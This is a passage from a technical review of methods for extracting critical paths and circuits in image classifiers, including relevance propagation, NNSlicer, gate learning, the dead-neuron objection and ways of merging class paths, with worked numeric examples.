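Xie and colleagues take their critical decision paths from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues developed to show how much each pixel contributes to a classification. The predicted class's neuron starts with a relevance equal to its score. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their products. From neuron j, input i receives

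Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and zⱼ is its value before ReLU. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from all of them. If the neuron in the first table belongs to the predicted class, its relevance of 0.90 splits into 0.30 for A, 0.80 for B, −0.30 for C and 0.10 for D. The total remains 0.90, and it stays the same in every layer down to the pixels. This is the conservation rule.

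To extract a path, Xie and colleagues rank the neurons in a layer by relevance. They keep the highest-ranked neurons with positive relevance until the sum of their relevances exceeds a fraction α of the class score. They tried values of α from 0.7 to 1.

This resembles the effective path, but it accounts for how much each kept neuron contributes to the class score. Take a class score of 10, to which neuron P contributes 4, neuron Q contributes 2 and four other neurons contribute 1 each. At θ = 0.5, the effective path keeps P and Q. Suppose P gets 60% of its value from X and 40% from Y, while Q gets 70% from Z and 30% from X. The effective path then keeps X and Z, since each supplies over half of one neuron's value. If the four other neurons draw on different inputs, the relevances are 3.0 for X, 1.6 for Y and 1.4 for Z. The effective path therefore drops Y and keeps Z, even though Y is more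 relevant because P contributes twice as much as Q.

Relevance also recovers some of the missing negative evidence. C has a relevance of −0.30, so it can't enter the path. But if one of C's inputs lowers C's value from 1.5 to 1.0, that input receives −0.5 / 1.0 × −0.30 = +0.15. The input supports the class by reducing C, which counts against it, so Xie and colleagues' rule can select it. The effective path can't reach this input through C, because it never traces C. Neither method can detect a completely inactive suppressor, since it has no relevance to pass on.

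In practice, relevance is only approximately conserved. Bach and colleagues show that a neuron's bias absorbs or adds some relevance, and that the shares can become very large when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel out. For example, another neuron in Gan and colleagues' example layer has products of 0.06, 0.12, 0.08, −0.10 and −0.10. These add up to 0.06, so the largest input receives twice the relevance of the neuron it feeds. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents such large shares, but it makes some relevance disappear.

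Conservation also does not prove that a division is right. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the output, which makes no sense for most classifiers.

Ablation gives better evidence. Xie and colleagues removed the neurons on each training image's path, separately removed all the neurons outside it, and counted how often the prediction changed in each case. The table shows results for two versions of VGG-16, one for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and one for ten ImageNet classes. "Kept" is the share of neurons on the path, averaged over layers, and "changed" is the share of predictions that changed after removing the neurons outside it.

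| α | CIFAR-10: kept | CIFAR-10: changed | ImageNet: kept | ImageNet: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.2% | 12.1% | 41.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 13.3% | 1.5% | 51.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.9 | 17.9% | 0.1% | 65.9% | 13.2% |
| 1.0 | 33.8% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the path changed more than 99% of predictions in every case. On CIFAR-10, a path with 13.3% of the neurons reproduces 98.5% of the predictions, although the extraction procedure does not require it to. On ImageNet, the paths are fairly large, and even one that keeps two thirds of the neurons fails to reproduce 13% of the predictions. The architecture is the same for both datasets, so path size depends heavily on the task and the images as well as on the network's design.

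Xie and colleagues also divided each path into fifths by relevance and removed one fifth at a time. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removing the most relevant fifth changed 97.9% of predictions, and removing the least relevant changed 22.6%. Both removals involve the same number of neurons, so the difference shows that the relevance ranking is informative. Wang and colleagues' ablations left this in doubt for gate values. In a 12-layer network trained on the same images, removing the top fifth changed only 9.1% of predictions and removing the bottom fifth changed 0.6%, although removing the whole path changed all of them. The important neurons in this network seem able to compensate for the loss of others.

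The method is also fast because it needs one backward pass and one ranking per layer instead of one per neuron. Extracting 1,000 paths from VGG-16 took 35 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 60 seconds on ImageNet.

### Slices that keep negative contributions

Program slicing is another way to trace a result backwards. If a variable ends up with the wrong value, a programmer can extract just the statements that might have affected it. Dynamic slicing does this for one particular run. NNSlicer, a tool introduced in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), does the same for a network's output.

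The NNSlicer paper objects that the effective path misses negative contributions and includes neurons that have large values on every image. Such a neuron may supply much of a score without distinguishing one image from another. NNSlicer therefore computes each neuron's average activation over the training set and works with differences from that average. In a convolutional layer, it also averages over positions, so its unit there is the channel.

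The four inputs from the first table show how much this changes. The averages here are invented for illustration.

| Input | Activation | Average | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

On an average image the neuron's value would be 0.77, so 0.90 is 0.13 above normal. NNSlicer scores each input by multiplying the last column by this 0.13 and by the neuron's own contribution. It then discards the inputs with the smallest scores, as long as their combined effect stays below a share θ of the neuron's value. A higher θ therefore gives a smaller slice, the opposite of what it does in the effective path. At θ = 0.1, NNSlicer can discard D and B, whose combined effect is 0.04 / 0.90, or about 4%. Discarding C as well would raise this to 12%, so the slice keeps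 A with a score of +1 and C with −1. The effective path at θ = 0.5 kept only B, so the two methods select no inputs in common for this neuron.

NNSlicer records only the sign of each contribution, because the sizes aren't comparable across layer types. When a neuron feeds several others, NNSlicer adds up the signs of its contributions and drops it from the slice if they sum to zero. This could discard a neuron that strongly supports one part of the decision and weakly opposes another.

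Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by pruning a CIFAR-10 network to serve only some of its classes. They removed the synapses that contributed least to those classes and didn't retrain. With 55% of the weights removed, the network pruned with NNSlicer still had about 80% accuracy on the chosen classes. Accuracy was low when they used effective path to choose the synapses, and even removing the smallest weights worked better than effective path at moderate levels of pruning. In another test, they hid half of a network's parameters from an attacker who tried to recover them by retraining. The attacker's accuracy on the protected classes stayed below 10% when the researchers used NNSlicer to choose which parameters to hide, compared with 90% when they used effective path.

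These results support the view that the effective path leaves out much of what a network needs. They don't show which of the two objections accounts for this, because NNSlicer adds negative contributions and a baseline at the same time. Later work still uses slices to edit networks. *NeuSemSlice* (2024) describes preserving critical neurons when restructuring a model and training the non-critical ones when adding to it.

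The method is slow. Zhang and colleagues took about 4 seconds to extract a slice for one image on LeNet, a small digit classifier, 39 seconds on ResNet-10 and 553 seconds on ResNet-18, where the backward trace took 543 of those seconds. Processing images in batches reduced the ResNet-18 time to about 45 seconds per image, and they estimate that preparing a detector for a large network could take several days on one machine.

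## Why different methods find different paths

Extraction methods can select very different units from the same network and image. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit or cut-off, but Khakzar and colleagues identify a deeper problem. When a method searches for a small subnetwork with the same output as the full network, the subnetwork it finds may produce that output in a way the full network never did.

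### The dead-neuron objection

The argument has three premises:

1. Many small subnetworks can reproduce the network's output on one image.
2. Removing an active neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which can switch on neurons that were dead when the full network processed the image.
3. A path built from such neurons doesn't describe the original computation, because they contributed nothing to it.

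If all three are right, a path can reproduce the output without being critical.

The first premise is easy to accept for a network like VGG-16, which has about 13 million neurons. In a doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Feature Attribution*, Khakzar calls it intuitive that several subsets of so many neurons can produce the same output for one input. The two paths that Cao and colleagues found for one picture of a deer are a small example.

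An example with three neurons shows how the second premise works. On some image, neuron A has the value 1 and neuron B has the value 2. Neuron C has a bias of 1 and receives B's value with a weight of −1, so its value is max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 and it is dead. The class score is A + B + 3C = 3. A and B feed the score directly, as the shortcuts in a ResNet allow. The table shows what happens when only some of the neurons remain.

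| Neurons kept | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| A and C | 1 | – | 1 | 4 |
| B and C | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C alone | – | – | 1 | 3 |

A and B together produced the original score, but C alone gives the same score with one fewer neuron. A search for the smallest sufficient set would therefore select C, which was inactive on this image. Without B suppressing it, C gets its value entirely from its bias, so C alone would give a score of 3 for any image, including a blank one.

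The objection applies to methods, such as gate learning, that run a thinned-out network and judge it by its output. The effective path and relevance propagation avoid it because they trace values from the original run, where a dead neuron contributes nothing. The objection also applies to the objective that Liu and colleagues state, but not to their approximation of it, which uses only the original run.

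The third premise is more open to dispute because it treats zero as the natural baseline. Suppose a neuron averages 0.5 over the training images, has a weight of −0.3 towards the class, and is dead on this image. Compared with an average image, its inactivity raises the class score by 0.15. If activations are measured as differences from their averages, as Zhang and colleagues do, this dead neuron does help to explain the answer. But that doesn't justify a path containing neurons that became active during pruning, because it was their inactivity that supported the class.

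The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test on language models in which setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

### A pruning procedure designed to fail

To show that the objective really allows irrelevant paths, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a procedure that looks for them on purpose, which they call pathological greedy pruning:

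1. Start with every neuron in the network.
2. Score each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient and ignoring the sign.
3. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, but skip any neuron whose score is zero.
4. Recompute the scores and repeat until only the chosen share of neurons remains.

This procedure keeps dead neurons while it removes active ones, whereas a normal procedure would remove the dead neurons first because they score zero. Some of the dead neurons then become active and produce the output in place of the removed ones.

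They ran the method on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, down to a density of 10%. About 69% of the neurons in the resulting paths were originally dead, or roughly 900,000 of the 1.3 million in each path. When gate learning started with every gate at 1, only about 8% of the neurons in its paths were originally dead.

According to Khakzar's thesis, roughly 60% of a VGG network's neurons are active on an average image, so a path of randomly chosen neurons would be about 40% dead. The greedy procedure selects dead neurons much more often than chance, as its designers intended, while gate learning selects them at about a fifth of the chance rate.

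The 69% figure proves that such paths exist, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary search would find one. The 8% figure is more relevant to published work because it comes from a method that was not designed to fail, yet still selected a few neurons that played no part in the original computation. Every method based on the pruning objective also selected some originally dead neurons at densities of 20% and 1%.

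Khakzar and colleagues' version of gate learning has a gate for each neuron, whereas Wang and colleagues' original method has one for each channel. A channel usually covers many positions, some active and some dead, and its gate keeps or removes them together. The 8% therefore doesn't translate directly into a share of wrongly selected channels. The equivalent mistake would be to select a channel that was zero at every position. This is probably rarer in early layers, where channels have thousands of positions.

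### How the starting value protects gate learning

Khakzar and colleagues also started the gates at random values between 0 and 1. The resulting paths differed much more from the originally active neurons. The objective, network and images were the same, so the starting values alone account for the difference.

This is probably because every gate starts at 1, so the first run is identical to the original. An inactive neuron's gate then multiplies zero, so only the penalty changes the gate. The neuron can enter the path only if shrinking other gates activates it before its own gate reaches zero.

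With random gates, the first run already differs from the original network's computation. The gates average 0.5, so each layer passes on about half of its signal. If the biases were all zero, 13 gated layers would reduce the signal to about 1/8,000 of its original strength. Real biases don't shrink with the signal, so they have far more influence in the late layers than they did originally. For example, a neuron with a bias of 0.5 whose inputs add up to −0.8 is inactive, because the total is −0.3. If its inputs shrink by half, the total becomes 0.1 and the neuron becomes active, even though no other neuron has been removed.

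Wang and colleagues started every gate at 1, which probably kept their procedure close to the active neurons. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is why the procedure found meaningful paths. The objective alone wouldn't keep it there, because it rewards any small set of open gates that gives the right output. Wang and colleagues don't discuss their choice of starting value. Someone who used their objective with a different starting value, a longer search or another optimiser might stray from the active neurons without noticing, since the prediction would still be the same.

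A direct remedy would be to fix the gates of originally dead neurons at zero. The thesis mentions a similar rule from research on image masks, which looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the output. Such searches can end in trivial solutions that resemble adversarial images. Blocking the gradient through initially inactive neurons was by itself quite effective at preventing this.

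### Two contribution scores

The alternative that Khakzar and colleagues propose is to score each neuron's contribution to the original output and keep the highest scorers. If *f* is the output for the class and *a* is the neuron's activation, the simpler score is

|a × ∂f/∂a|.

This measure estimates how much the output would change if the activation fell to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate. It ignores the sign of that change, so a neuron that strongly lowers the class score ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. The effective path would omit the neuron that lowers the score.

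The other score uses integrated gradients. Instead of taking the gradient only at the actual activation, it averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values, and then multiplies this average by *a*:

a × ∫ ∂f(αa)/∂a dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 runs of the network. The score approximates the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a result among the members of a team. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added to each possible combination of the other neurons in its layer. Calculating this exactly is infeasible because even a layer of 100 neurons has 2⁹⁹ such combinations for each neuron.

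Both scores are zero for a dead neuron because both multiply by its activation. The exact Shapley value is also zero, because adding a neuron with zero activation doesn't change the next layer's inputs, and therefore doesn't change the output, whichever other neurons are present.

The two scores can disagree about active neurons, particularly when some of them duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons detect dog ears, each has the value 1, and the dog score grows with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. The sum is now 2, so a small change in either neuron has no effect, and the gradient and simple score of both are zero. If both activations rise together from zero, the gradient is 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 from then on. Its average is 0.5, so each neuron gets an integrated score of 0.5, and these add up to the full 1 that the ears added to the dog score.

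With integrated gradients, the scores in any layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with the whole layer set to zero. Khakzar and colleagues rely on this property to rank neurons from all layers in a single list. A path of 10% density can therefore keep half of the neurons in one layer and almost none in another, which isn't possible with methods that select a fixed share of each layer.

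In the three-neuron example, the simple score gives 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, while integrated gradients give 1, −1 and 0. While B is below 1, C is active and B suppresses it, which lowers the class score by three points for every point C falls. Raising B helps the class only after C reaches zero. The negative score matches the effect of removing B from the full network, which activates C and raises the class score from 3 to 4. The simple score better describes the original run, in which B added 2 and C added nothing.

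Neither score can place a dead neuron on the path, but dead neurons can still influence which active ones the integrated score selects. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether "critical" means that a neuron helped produce the answer or that removing it would change the answer.

### Overlap between methods

Khakzar and colleagues compared the paths from these methods by their Jaccard overlap, using the same 1,000 images and the same density of 10%. Among the methods based on the pruning objective, only gate learning with gates initialized at 1 produced paths that clearly resembled those from the contribution scores. This also held at densities of 20% and 1%. Paths from different pruning methods had so little in common that Khakzar and colleagues describe them as not overlapping, and they take this as evidence that many paths satisfy the objective.

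The shares of dead neurons explain part of this result. A contribution score selects only active neurons, so its path can share at most 31% of its neurons with a greedy path of equal size that is 69% dead. The Jaccard overlap is then at most 0.31 / (2 − 0.31), or 0.18. For gate learning that starts at 1, where 8% are dead, the limit is 0.92 / 1.08, or 0.85. These are averages, and the actual overlap can be far lower because two paths can contain only active neurons and still differ.

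Avoiding dead neurons also raises the overlap expected by chance. Two paths at this density would overlap by about 0.05 if they drew at random from all neurons. If both draw only from the 60% that are active, each takes one in six of them, and the expected overlap rises to 0.09. Comparisons between contribution-based methods should use 0.09 as the chance level, because avoiding dead neurons is only the first step towards finding critical ones.

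Khakzar and colleagues also found that the paths from their two contribution scores became more alike towards the final layers. In the last hidden layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so each gradient is constant and the two contribution scores are equal except for their sign. Further back, more ReLUs lie between a neuron and the output, and each can switch on or off as the activations rise from zero. A path confined to the last few layers, like those that Gan and colleagues trace to save time, should therefore depend less on the choice of contribution score than a path through the whole network.

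### Counting every possible path

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every path and count the ones that work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for circuits, a common name for subnetworks that account for some behaviour. They trained a network to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, with 18 connections in all. They then ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error.

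The 85 circuits also had an average of 536 possible interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns logic gates such as AND and OR to a circuit's neurons in a way that is consistent with their activations. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation, counting each combination of a circuit and an interpretation separately. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons.

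The numbers fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more to do has less spare capacity. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so a large classifier may not have fewer alternatives even if it has 1,000 classes to learn.

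All these networks were fully connected, so the counts don't carry over to convolutional ones. But their circuits had to be right for every input in the test data, whereas a critical path only has to preserve the answer on one image. Any subnetwork that works on all images also works on each one, so the looser requirement allows at least as many solutions.

Choosing the smallest circuit is not a reliable way to decide between explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that size couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In the three-neuron example above, the smallest sufficient set was the wrong one.

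They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control what a network does, several explanations can serve equally well. For example, a detector of adversarial images could use any path that reliably differs between normal and adversarial images. The claim that each class has its own path is harder to support, because a method with thousands of adequate paths to choose from for "dog" and for "truck" could by chance pick two that hardly overlap.

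### Repeating the extraction

Most recent work on whether circuits are reproducible concerns language models, where researchers extract a circuit, usually made up of connections, from a set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.561 between circuits extracted from random resamples of the same data. Overlap was lower in larger models.

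Circuits with low overlap can still behave similarly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes circuits extracted from three different samples of similar text. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, 68–73% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, but in the larger Pythia-1.4b only 21–27% did. Even so, a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample's test data as on its own, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017.

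Some of the variation comes from the extraction method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits from four separate sets of 1,000 examples for each task and finds that a modified method produces more stable circuits. These circuits were about as faithful to the full model as those from the original method, so the improvement didn't come from selecting irrelevant connections that happened to be stable.

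These results give a baseline for judging differences between classes. If two extractions of the "dog" path from different dog photographs overlap by 0.4, an overlap of 0.4 between "dog" and "truck" is not evidence that the classes use separate paths. Some overlap also occurs by chance, so *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares each overlap with that of random selections of the same size. At a sparsity level labelled 25%, the observed overlap was 0.287 and the random overlap was 0.215. At 90%, they were 0.167 and 0.109. The excess over chance was therefore nearly the same at both levels, at 0.07 and 0.06.

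*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports extracting each class's circuit 20 times from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, using samples of 8 to 128 images. The overlap between extractions rose steadily with the number of images, so a class path extracted from a handful of photographs may depend heavily on those particular photographs.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for convolutional networks. It extracts circuits from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 for 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 images per class. The method draws 1,000 random subsets of a class's images by deleting each image with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20 images per subset. It selects the highest-scoring channels for each subset and keeps only the channels selected for more than 95% of the subsets.

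This vote comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the channels that pass would also pass if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* images, where *r* is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

τ is the required level of agreement and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image out of 50. Raising p to 0.99 extends it to 59 images, but each subset of a 50-image class would then contain half an image on average. Anani and colleagues needed 1,000 images per class to make that setting work.

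Across 40 repetitions of the whole procedure with different random seeds, the circuits for a class overlapped by 0.973 on average. But every repetition used the same network and the same 50 images, so this mainly shows that 1,000 subsets are enough to average out the randomness of the sampling. In a more demanding test, circuits were extracted again from unusual images of the same classes, such as objects in odd poses or bad weather, and the certified circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones.

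Stability still doesn't guarantee that a circuit describes the full network. When Anani and colleagues set all other channels of ResNet-101 to zero, the certified circuits classified 95% of their classes' images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the certified circuits classified 94% correctly and the full network 7%. The circuits can't be reproducing the full network's computation on images that only they classify correctly. The test also includes only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

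*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a similar effect. Circuits for visual categories often scored higher than the unpruned network as they were pruned, with a median peak of 188% of its score when 13.3% of the connections were left. The paper proposes that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, pruning a network down to one class's circuit removes much of the competition that shaped the original decision, as removing B did for C.

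### Thresholds and retrained networks

Changing the threshold affects some methods predictably. A method that ranks neurons once and keeps the top share gives nested paths, so its path at 5% density lies within its path at 10%. The overlap between the two is exactly 0.5, even though the ranking hasn't changed. Effective paths are also nested, because raising θ only adds to the inputs kept for each neuron. Gate learning may not give nested paths, because each new penalty weight requires a new search, which can swap channels as well as add or drop them.

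For a single image, contribution scores, backward traces and gate learning from a fixed start each give the same path on every run, whatever the random seed. But there may be many equally good paths, and a fixed rule can pick the same one every time.

The hardest test would be to train the same convolutional network several times from different random starting weights and compare the class paths. No published study seems to have done this. One difficulty is that swapping two channels, along with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so channel 17 in one copy may correspond to channel 203 in another, or to none. The Jaccard overlap between copies is therefore meaningless until researchers match the channels. They could avoid matching by checking whether the same pairs of classes have the most similar paths in every copy.

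## Merging the paths of many images into a class path

A class path has to summarise hundreds or thousands of image paths that agree only in part, and the merging rule determines which units survive. Suppose four photographs of dogs, two side views and two close-ups of faces, give these contribution scores in one layer:

| Channel | Side view 1 | Side view 2 | Face 1 | Face 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
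| Fur | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Legs | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Snout | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Leash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

A channel counts as critical for an image if its score is above zero. Taking the union of the critical channels across images keeps all four: fur, legs, snout and leash. Keeping only the channels that are critical for more than 70% of the images leaves just fur. Applying the same rule separately to the side views and the faces gives two paths, one with fur and legs and the other with fur and snout. Keeping the two channels with the highest average score gives fur and leash, because a single photograph raises the leash average to 1.75, while legs and snout each average 1.5.

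### Union

Qiu and colleagues trace the effective path of every training image that the network classifies correctly, then take the union of the paths in each class. A neuron, synapse or weight belongs to the class path if it is critical for at least one of these images. Gan and colleagues do the same with neurons. They store each path as a string of bits, one per neuron, so merging two paths only requires a bitwise OR. New training images can be added to the class path later without rebuilding it.

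The rule is simple, but it gives a unit that is critical for one image the same status as a unit that is critical for all of them. If a unit is critical for a share p of a class's images, the chance that it enters a union of n randomly chosen images is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of images for which the unit is critical | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
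| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

ImageNet has roughly 1,000 images per class. With that many, a unit that matters for one dog image in a hundred is almost certain to be on the dog path, so one might expect class paths to keep growing until they contain nearly the whole network.

Gan and colleagues report that a class path starts to level off at around 100 images, and that adding more doesn't turn every bit to 1. Going from 100 to 1,000 images would add to the union 37% of the neurons that are critical for 1% of the class's images, and 54% of those critical for 0.1%. If the union gains little over that range, there can't be many such neurons, so most must be critical either for at least a few percent of the class's images or for almost none.

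This evidence isn't enough to change "almost none" to "none". If a unit is missing from the paths of 1,000 random images, we can be 95% confident only that its frequency is below about 0.3%. Levelling off also doesn't show that the excluded units belong to other classes, since some of them may never be critical for any class.

Qiu and colleagues avoid using the Jaccard overlap to compare an image's path with its class path, because the class path is so much larger that the overlap would be close to zero. When one path lies inside another, their Jaccard overlap is the ratio of their sizes. Averaged over the images that went into the union, this ratio equals the average frequency of the synapses on the class path. A value near zero means the typical synapse on a class path is critical for only a small share of the class's images. A frequency of about 5% would fit both observations, since it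 gives a low overlap and a union that is 99% complete after 100 images. The match is loose, because Gan and colleagues count neurons rather than synapses, but it suggests that most of a union path is irrelevant to any particular image.

Tracing so many images also takes a long time. At the speeds that Qiu and colleagues measured, a million full traces, run one after another, would take about 17 days on AlexNet and over two years on ResNet-50. Stopping at 100 images per class would cut these times tenfold. Zhao and colleagues object to the computation needed to profile every image and then merge the results. They instead use a random search to look for a class's chain of neurons directly, without summarising the paths of individual images. Since separate searches can end on different chains, they keep several per class.

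### The density of merged paths

Qiu and colleagues also merged the paths of all training images, whatever their class. With θ at 0.5, these unions contain the following shares of each network's synapses:

| Network | Synapse density |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

In AlexNet, nearly 80% of synapses are on no class's path. The dog and truck paths, for example, leave out many of the same synapses, so a class path's sparsity doesn't by itself show that the path is specialised.

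Part of the explanation is that the tracing rule excludes negative weights after the first layer, however many images go into the union. If about half of a network's weights are negative, the highest possible density is about 50%. On that assumption, AlexNet's union contains about 40% of the eligible synapses and Inception-v4's contains over 80%.

Qiu and colleagues point out that these densities, despite covering the whole training set, are similar to the single-image densities that Wang and colleagues found for learned gates. On VGG-16, Qiu's figure is 17.2% of synapses and Wang's is 13.5% of channels, so the two aren't directly comparable. A path that keeps 13.5% of the channels in every layer contains only about 0.135², or 1.8%, of the synapses. Conversely, a union could include every neuron in a network and still have a low synapse density.

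Path density also varies widely between layers, which the overall figures don't show. Qiu and colleagues found that the first convolutional layer of LeNet has a much denser path than the later ones, which fits the view that early layers detect simple features that all classes share. In ResNet-50, the first two layers are dense, and so are the layers just before a skip connection, a shortcut that carries a layer's output past several later layers. They suggest that skip connections help paths to form. The extraction rule may be responsible instead, because a neuron that feeds both the next layer and a shortcut can be selected through either one, which makes it more likely to join the path.

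The density of class paths also changes during training. In a ResNet, it was steady at first and then fell rapidly. Later, the synapse density stopped falling and the weight density rose slightly. The size of a merged path therefore depends on training as well as on the architecture and the tracing rule.

Finally, Qiu and colleagues plotted how the union grows on ResNet-50 as they add ImageNet classes one at a time. It grows quickly over the first 50 classes and more slowly after that. They take the fast start as a sign of specialised paths and link the slowdown to ImageNet's roughly 100 basic categories, within which classes share more of their paths. But the growth of any union slows down, because more of each later path is already in it. If each class path were a random 5% of the eligible synapses, the union would cover 40% of them after 10 classes and 92% after 50, even with no hierarchy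 of categories. A better test would be whether the union grows more slowly over 50 breeds of dog than over 50 unrelated classes.

### Clusters and a frequency threshold

Xie and colleagues keep the information about frequency that a union discards, and they allow a class to have several paths. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group the training images by the class that the network predicts.
2. Represent each image's path as a list of ones and zeros, one per neuron, and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the paths of each class into k groups.
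3. Take the union of the paths in each cluster, and give each neuron a weight equal to the share of the cluster's images whose paths contain it.
4. Keep the neurons whose weight is above a threshold β.

They call the result an abstract path. They group images by prediction, so misclassified images contribute to the path, but Qiu and colleagues leave such images out. One misclassified image shifts each neuron's weight only slightly, whereas in a union it would add its whole path.

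They tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 with 1, 4, 7 and 10 clusters per class, and repeated their ablation test with the abstract paths. This time they removed the same neurons for every image in a cluster. These are some of the results for an AlexNet trained on photographs of house numbers:

| Clusters per class | β | Neurons kept | Predictions changed by removing the path | Predictions changed by removing the rest |
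|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 17.3% | 99.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.7% | 50.9% | 37.6% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 7.6% | 80.0% | 26.7% |
| 7 | 0.9 | 8.0% | 90.5% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 8.6% | 92.9% | 17.7% |

With one cluster, the strict threshold excludes many important neurons, like those for the legs and snout in the dog example. Clustering recovers some of them, because a neuron used by only one type of image can be common within that type's cluster. The benefit is less consistent across all five networks, and it often comes with a wider path. On VGG-16 with ten ImageNet classes, going from one cluster to ten at β = 0.6 widened the paths from 41.5% to 73.2% of the neurons.

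The clusters seem to correspond to visible types in at least some cases. In a small network for handwritten digits, one cluster contained fours that resemble nines, and another contained slightly slanted fives. The paths of two images from the same cluster had an average overlap of 0.708. For two images of the same digit from different clusters, the average was 0.381, about the same as for images of different digits (0.391).

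Each digit seems to have one main path and a few unusual variants, rather than four equally important paths. The average overlap between any two images of the same digit was 0.628. If all these figures are averages over pairs of images, both images must be in the same cluster in about three quarters of same-digit pairs, which requires the largest cluster to hold at least three quarters of the images. On the ImageNet classes, clustering didn't make paths within a group more alike. The average overlap was 0.546 within clusters and 0.549 within whole classes.

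Wang and colleagues found similar types by clustering the gate values of images within an ImageNet class. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one cluster mainly contained side views and another contained anglers squatting with their catch. A third held harder cases, including a rotated photograph. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged such groupings for 100 classes. They found the groups based on gates more consistent than groups based on ordinary activations in 52% of comparisons, and less consistent in 22%. Against groups based on the Feedback Network's gates, the figures were 38% and 35%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 400 judgements.

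### Paths that accept everything

For VGG-16 on ImageNet, Xie and colleagues find that a path shared by a whole class preserves predictions better than a path made for each image, even though it keeps fewer neurons. This is odd, and the result looks too good. An image's own path at α = 0.7 keeps 41.1% of the neurons, and removing the rest changes 12.5% of predictions. The abstract path for a class, with one cluster and β = 0.9, keeps 17.7% of the neurons, and removing the rest changes 1.7% of predictions.

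A possible explanation is that the class path gives the same answer for any image. The test can't rule that out because it uses only images of the class itself, as does Anani and colleagues' test of certified circuits.

*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) describes this problem in a related method. The method builds a module for each class by dropping only the neurons that are inactive for every training image of the class, so the module is a union of active rather than critical neurons. Such a module tends to recognise any input as its own class. To correct this, the method also uses images from other classes, about as many in total as from the class itself, and restores the neurons that respond to them. With 200 classes and 1,000 images of the target class, it uses five images from each of the other 199.

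A frequency threshold that counts only images of one class can keep neurons that aren't specific to that class. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) uses such a threshold, based on activity rather than contribution, so a neuron that is often active for several classes goes into the module of each. Raising the threshold makes the modules smaller but may remove neurons they need.

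### Whether gate values can be merged

Qiu and colleagues argue that only binary paths can be merged. A gate can take a different value between 0 and 10 on every image, so a class description built from gate values would grow with each image added, while the union of binary paths stays the same length.

This claim is too strong in general. Wang and colleagues themselves mention that a threshold turns the gates into a yes-or-no list, and such lists could be merged by union. Averaging each gate over the images of a class, or taking its maximum, would also give a list with one number per channel.

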